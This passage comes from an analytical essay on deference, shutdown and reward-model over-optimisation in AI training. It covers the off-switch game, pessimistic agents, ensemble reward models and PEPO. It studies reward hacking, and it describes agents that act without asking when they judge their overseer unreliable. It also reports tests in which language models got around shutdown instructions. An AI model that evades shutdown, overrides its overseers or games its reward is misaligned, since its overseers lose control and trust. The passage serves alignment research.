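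Neth argues that such models don't guarantee that an AI will defer, and gives two reasons. One is that the AI may not value information. He mentions agents that weight bad outcomes more heavily or use imprecise probabilities, and thinks designers could reasonably want such agents.

This reason is weaker than it looks in the off-switch game. If the overseer never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, deferring dominates acting, so no agent with a monotone rule strictly prefers to act, however much it dislikes information. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that, when her decision takes effect automatically, refusal has to come from misleading signals. If there is only one proposal, letting the agent choose again after an error-free answer changes nothing, because the agent then knows that acting is at least as good as stopping (after "yes") or the reverse (after "no"). An error-free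 answer can be unwelcome only if the agent has at least three options, as in the CVaR example with the question about r1.

Neth's other reason, misleading signals, is stronger and applies to ordinary expected-utility agents. In the case where U lies between −10 and 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41m if Alice gives the wrong answer with probability m, whether through a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. Once m exceeds about 1.2%, this falls below 40, the value of acting, so the robot books without asking. If the robot could listen and still decide for itself, it would have no reason not to listen, but at m = 2% it would book whatever she said.

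Neth argues that a well-informed robot should overrule an overseer who is probably mistaken only if the robot's prior is sensible. Uncertainty about the goal was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but specifying the right prior may be just as hard. A bad prior is most dangerous when the robot's actions are irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

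Some caution helps here, because it can lead an agent to ask where an expected-reward agent wouldn't. With 2% errors in the same case, a CVaR agent asks for every q between about 0.11 and 0.8. Below this range the agent is too cautious and stays idle, and above it the agent books without asking. At q = 0.2, for instance, deferring scores 2.4, while acting and switching off both score 0. The exact range depends on the prior, so this doesn't answer Neth's point about priors.

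### Incomplete preferences

So far the agent has always been able to rank its options. The first stage in the derivation of maxmin from unanimity did not require this. If the hypotheses disagree about two policies, the agent may leave them unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that agents need such incomplete preferences and that overseers have them too.

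They treat the game as one in which the overseer signals her preferences by choosing between options, and the robot learns her utility function from those choices. They prove that a robot with a rational overseer always stays under supervision. If her reasoning is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility, which a reward model that outputs a single number can't do.

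Labellers usually have to pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them, so the same person may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that this person looks irrational to a robot that assumes she can rank everything. As we have just seen, a robot has less reason to defer to an overseer whose choices look unreliable. Letting people say "I can't compare these" would remove this misleading evidence that they are unreliable.

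Incomplete preferences don't determine what the agent does, though. In the running example no policy dominates another, so the agent could still pick the bold one. It needs a further rule, such as asking the overseer whenever the hypotheses disagree.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose the stricter approach of using *lexicographic* utilities, where the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If obeying a shutdown instruction had some finite value instead, a sufficiently valuable task would outweigh it. They cite tests in which several language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction to finish a task.

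This also removes the need to measure obedience and the task on a common scale. But real agents are never certain that they have understood an instruction. A strictly lexicographic agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce a one-in-a-billion chance of having missed one, and might do little except check. A designer can avoid this by treating small differences in probability as ties, but then has to choose a threshold, and a rule that ignores small differences can produce cyclic preferences.

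### A pessimist with a mentor

If a maxmin agent is idle because its alternative to acting is doing nothing, we can give it a better alternative, as Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter did in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent can, at any time, hand over control for one step to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent starts with a long list of models of the world and how it produces rewards. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability passes a threshold. The models it keeps form a credible region. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models. A higher threshold keeps more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

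To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior and estimates how well the mentor would do. It hands over, roughly, if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, so it is pessimistic about its own plans but not about the mentor's. A Wald agent in the hotel case gives up on asking because it judges asking by its worst case too. Cohen and Hutter's agent judges asking by the sampled estimate instead, so pessimism makes it ask more.

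The agent learns which models are wrong by watching the mentor, and its worst-case value rises. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of handing over to the mentor tends to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events to avoid. Both results require the true model to be on the agent's list.

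The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly, and it needs a mentor who is available at every step for as long as the learning takes. Its protection also covers only new kinds of event, so if the mentor has once driven over lava, the agent is no longer protected against doing the same.

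## Reward models in language model training

Cohen and Hutter's agent can always hand over to a mentor whose behaviour is acceptable. Developers of language models have a cruder safeguard of the same kind, which is to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model r to people's comparisons of responses and then train the language model π to maximise

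E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the response, and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π gives, so the penalty grows when π makes a response much more likely than it used to be. The policy that maximises this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B 2 points higher. At β = 1 the trained model gives B about 45% of the time, and at β = 0.5 about 86%. If those 2 points are an error in the reward model, a smaller β makes the trained model give the overrated answer more often.

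### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training still raises the score from the reward model but lowers the true quality of the responses. Measuring true quality would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the overseer with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model compares pairs of responses, a smaller proxy learns from those comparisons, and the language model trains against the proxy. The gold model then scores the result. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

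gain ≈ d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, it peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. Gao and colleagues found that they could hold a constant for proxies of every size and let only b vary. If a better proxy lowers b to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to a KL divergence of 20.

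Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the best policy, so that each policy implies a reward of β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, and fits that implied reward to the comparisons. DPO is still subject to overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the curve used for separate reward models also fits DPO and its relatives, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the overoptimisation.

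How far training can usefully go also depends on how many comparisons there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of those in the dataset are relevant. The best of n Gaussian draws is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting n to 2pM, the data support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations when pM is 1,000. A thousand times as many comparisons raise this limit only to 5.4.

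In their experiments, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters received up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The fit is a little surprising, because a real reward model can learn about one response from similar ones and the theory doesn't allow for that. Within the theory, the limit holds for every way of using the comparisons, so a cautious rule, though it can prevent a loss, can't supply information missing from the data.

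### Combining an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus k times the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with k = 0.5. The last column gives the entropic score at θ = 1 for comparison.

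| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −0.42 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 3 | 0 | −15 | 0.22 |

The mean selects C because of one ensemble member's score. A language model trained on the mean can exploit a single faulty reward model in the same way. The other rules select B.

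Each member of the ensemble is a reward hypothesis, so taking the minimum is a form of Wald's rule, applied to each response separately. The members' scores must share a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide. If one member's scores were all 20 points lower, that member would supply every minimum in the table and the other four would have no influence.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

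In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with the noisy labels. The minimum and the variance rule did not over-optimise, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

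Much of the benefit in best-of-n sampling came from using five models, since even averaging their scores worked well when the labels were clean. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, in which one network has three output layers, or heads. It performed about as well as three full reward models when judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. But heads that share a network might also share more errors, and a gold model with similar weaknesses would not reveal them.

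### One formula for the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives all three rules from the entropic formula with distortion penalty θ. The mean is the limit for very large θ, the minimum is the limit for very small θ, and the variance rule with k = 1/(2θ) is the Gaussian case. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming a shape for the uncertainty and a penalty for the adversary's distortion.

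They warn that the variance rule can score a response lower than every member of the ensemble does. No member scores Response C below 0, so no weighted average of their scores could be negative, yet the variance rule gives it −15. The entropic rule gives it 0.22. They also warn that small ensembles estimate variance poorly. With n members, the relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(n − 1)), which is about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

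Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because estimates of the distribution's finer features from a few scores are even less reliable than estimates of its variance. This advice seems doubtful when one score is far from the others, because that is when the Gaussian approximation is worst and an ensemble should be most useful.

They also set θ equal to β, so the developer has one fewer parameter to choose, and weakening the KL penalty automatically makes the method more cautious about the reward. They acknowledge that the two parameters serve different purposes. β limits how far the language model moves and θ expresses distrust of the reward model, so there is no strong reason for them to be equal.

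A second derivation in the same paper leads to the opposite attitude. Suppose the probability that a response is acceptable is proportional to exp(r/β), and we average this over the uncertain r, as a Bayesian would. The resulting score is

β · log E[exp(r/β)]

which increases with uncertainty. At β = 1, response C scores 13.4. Averaging over hypotheses in this way makes the language model *more* eager to exploit a faulty member, and the pessimism comes entirely from adding an adversary. The paper's contribution is theoretical, and its main text reports no experiments that compare the exact formula with the older rules.

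### Dividing by the uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides the mean value of an action by 1 plus a measure of uncertainty, instead of subtracting a penalty. The measure combines the standard deviation across an ensemble of value estimates with the standard deviation across simulated annotators. It therefore uses neither a minimum, as maxmin does, nor a tail, as CVaR does, and it mixes uncertainty about an action's value with disagreement between annotators.

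Division works as intended only for positive values. An action with a mean of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 2, which is suitably cautious. But an action with a mean of −10 and the same uncertainty scores −2, so it ranks above a guaranteed loss of 5. Singha's proof that the score falls as uncertainty rises assumes a positive mean, so Alice's robot would get no protection from lava that it already expects to be bad.

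The tests used gridworlds and simulated walking robots, not language models. In the grids, some cells are traps that give a misleading reward. The main result is a 93.6% reduction in trap visits, from about 4,290 to 274, over the last 100 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid. Another table in the paper lists 10 visits for the method over the same period on a grid of the same size. The agent's mean reward in the main comparison was only 1.23, although reaching the goal gives 10, so it may have avoided the traps largely by not doing the task.

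### Errors that every member shares

All of these ensemble methods depend on the members making different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because in some cases every member made similar errors. In the terms of the earlier sections, the true reward was missing from the set in those cases. Members pretrained separately, from different seeds, generalised better than members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Coste and colleagues used the second kind, which takes less compute to train.

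*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out how much a shared error costs. If each of J judges has error variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

s² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

When the pairwise correlation between judges is ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2. In one audit of real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

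Disagreement between the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were 2 points better. No calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart, whether it uses the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty.

The paper also reports a small test on problems with known correct answers. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each rule combined scores from five judges, each treated as one reward hypothesis, and picked the answer with the highest combined score. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum for 13, and the best single judge for 9. No rule was reliably better than the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage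 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, but every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of those problems. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so the test could easily miss a real difference between the rules.

### Why a lower bound protects where data are thin

The theoretical case for pessimism is stronger than these experiments suggest, but it covers only random error from limited data. Suppose one answer has a true reward of 1, estimated from 400 noisy measurements with a standard error of 0.05. Another thousand answers have a true reward of 0, each estimated from four measurements with a standard error of 0.5. The highest of those thousand estimates will be about 1.6, so a system that maximises estimated reward picks a worthless answer. If the system subtracts four standard errors from every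 estimate, the first answer scores about 0.8 and the highest of the others about −0.4.

The general argument takes three steps. Let w(π) be a margin of error, large enough that the estimated value of every policy π is within w(π) of its true value V(π). The lower bound is the estimate minus w(π). If the system chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, then for any other policy π*,

V(chosen) ≥ lower bound of chosen ≥ lower bound of π* ≥ V(π*) − 2w(π*)

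The loss compared with π* is therefore at most 2w(π*), which is small if the data cover π* well. A system that maximises the estimate can lose up to w(π*) + w(chosen), and w(chosen) may be huge because a high estimate often results from a large error. Aouad and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues (2023) with showing that ordinary reward learning from comparisons can fail in this way while a pessimistic version succeeds.

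Theorists measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*. For a single prompt it is

C(π) = Σ_y π(y)²/π_data(y)

where π_data(y) is how often response y appears in the data. A policy that always gives a response making up half the data has a coefficient of 2. If the response makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, the coefficient is 10,000. Pessimistic methods need a low coefficient only for the policy they want to match. Ordinary DPO needs one for every policy it might choose, including bad ones that nobody would want to match.

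*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DPO with an ensemble method called PEPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one language model on each, using a slightly pessimistic version of DPO. Each model implies a reward function, and PEPO takes the minimum over these functions, so its worst case is over reward hypotheses.

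PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt. Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 71%, 14% and 14%. To sample from this distribution, the system can draw a response from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. When the members disagree, the system rejects more responses and takes longer. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" if sampling takes too long.

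Their theorem requires finite lists of prompts and responses, and the number of comparisons it needs for a given error grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses each, it needs more than 80 ensemble members for 95% confidence, and far more than a billion comparisons for a small error. The experiments on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used two or three members, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

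PEPO's results are still encouraging. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few rounds of training and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and stayed high. PEPO's best win rates were 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Those methods require knowledge of how the responses in the data were generated, but here the responses came from many other models, including GPT-4. Splitting the data too finely made PEPO worse on two of the models because each ensemble member then had less data to train on.

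Training the reward models in an ensemble on separate subsets of the comparisons gives them different random errors, but the comparisons still come from the same labellers. If the labellers all overrate confident-sounding answers, every model in the ensemble will too.

### The worst responses and the worst-off people

Other methods apply similar formulas to different problems. The tail can contain chance outcomes (here, the responses a language model samples) instead of reward hypotheses, as in the earlier discussion of CVaR.

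Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF in 2024. For each prompt, it maximises the CVaR of the reward (minus the KL penalty) over sampled responses, under one fixed reward model. The developer has to train a new language model for each tail fraction q. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead makes q an input, so one model can be more or less cautious on request.

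In a test on harmful requests with a 70-million-parameter language model, the average score over the worst fifth of responses was −2.83 before training. It rose to 8.54 with the adjustable model, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specially for q = 0.2 and 5.57 for one trained for q = 0.9. The harmfulness model that produced these scores was also the training objective. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the specially trained model in 56% of comparisons.

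Rare bad responses are also hard to train away, since ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a response only when it comes up in training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find low-reward responses, then train the main model to avoid them. The search favours responses in proportion to their probability times exp(−r × a constant), where r is the reward. This is the same tilt that the entropic adversary applies to hypotheses. In a toy test with two-word completions, ordinary training cut the probability of swear words quickly and then stalled, while the new method kept reducing it with almost no loss of average reward. The new method takes roughly twice as much computation per step. Like CVaR fine-tuning, it assumes the reward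 model is correct and looks for the worst responses under it.

A minimum can also be taken over groups of people. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns different reward models for groups with different preferences and maximises the average reward of the worst-off group. In the running example, r1, r2 and r3 would be the actual preferences of 60%, 30% and 10% of users. The smallest group would then be certain to lose 20 points under the bold policy, whereas under reward uncertainty the overseer has a 10% chance of losing 20. More evidence can rule out a reward hypothesis, but the group would still exist. The argument for the minimum is therefore about fairness, and someone who rejects maxmin as a response to ignorance could consistently accept it here.

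### When the "true" reward is another model

Most of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from experiments that measure agreement with a larger reward model (the gold model), not with people. The language-model test of the correlated-proxies method also used this design. The design lets researchers collect as many judgements as their computing resources allow, but the gold model and the proxies are all language models and may share weaknesses. A response that exploits a shared weakness would count as an improvement. The experiments could therefore understate over-optimisation, and they can't show whether an ensemble protects against errors that the gold model also makes.

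The artificial label noise used by Coste and colleagues has a related limitation. They flipped labels at random, and random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow. Human labellers also make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and collecting more comparisons reinforces these.

The choice of gold model, the stand-in for true quality, can matter a great deal. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compares two such stand-ins, held-out judges from different model families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The paper also proves that independent noise in a stand-in is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share, so a researcher with one imperfect stand-in can't tell which is present. Two stand-ins would separate these possibilities, but only if their own errors were unrelated.

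It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models. Barla and colleagues used models with up to 34 billion parameters, but most of the other experiments trained language models with fewer than 10 billion, and a more capable model may find errors in the reward model that a small one never reaches. Exact checkers, such as the one in the GSM8K test, remove the need for a gold model, but they exist mainly for mathematics and code, where there is little doubt about what the overseer wants.
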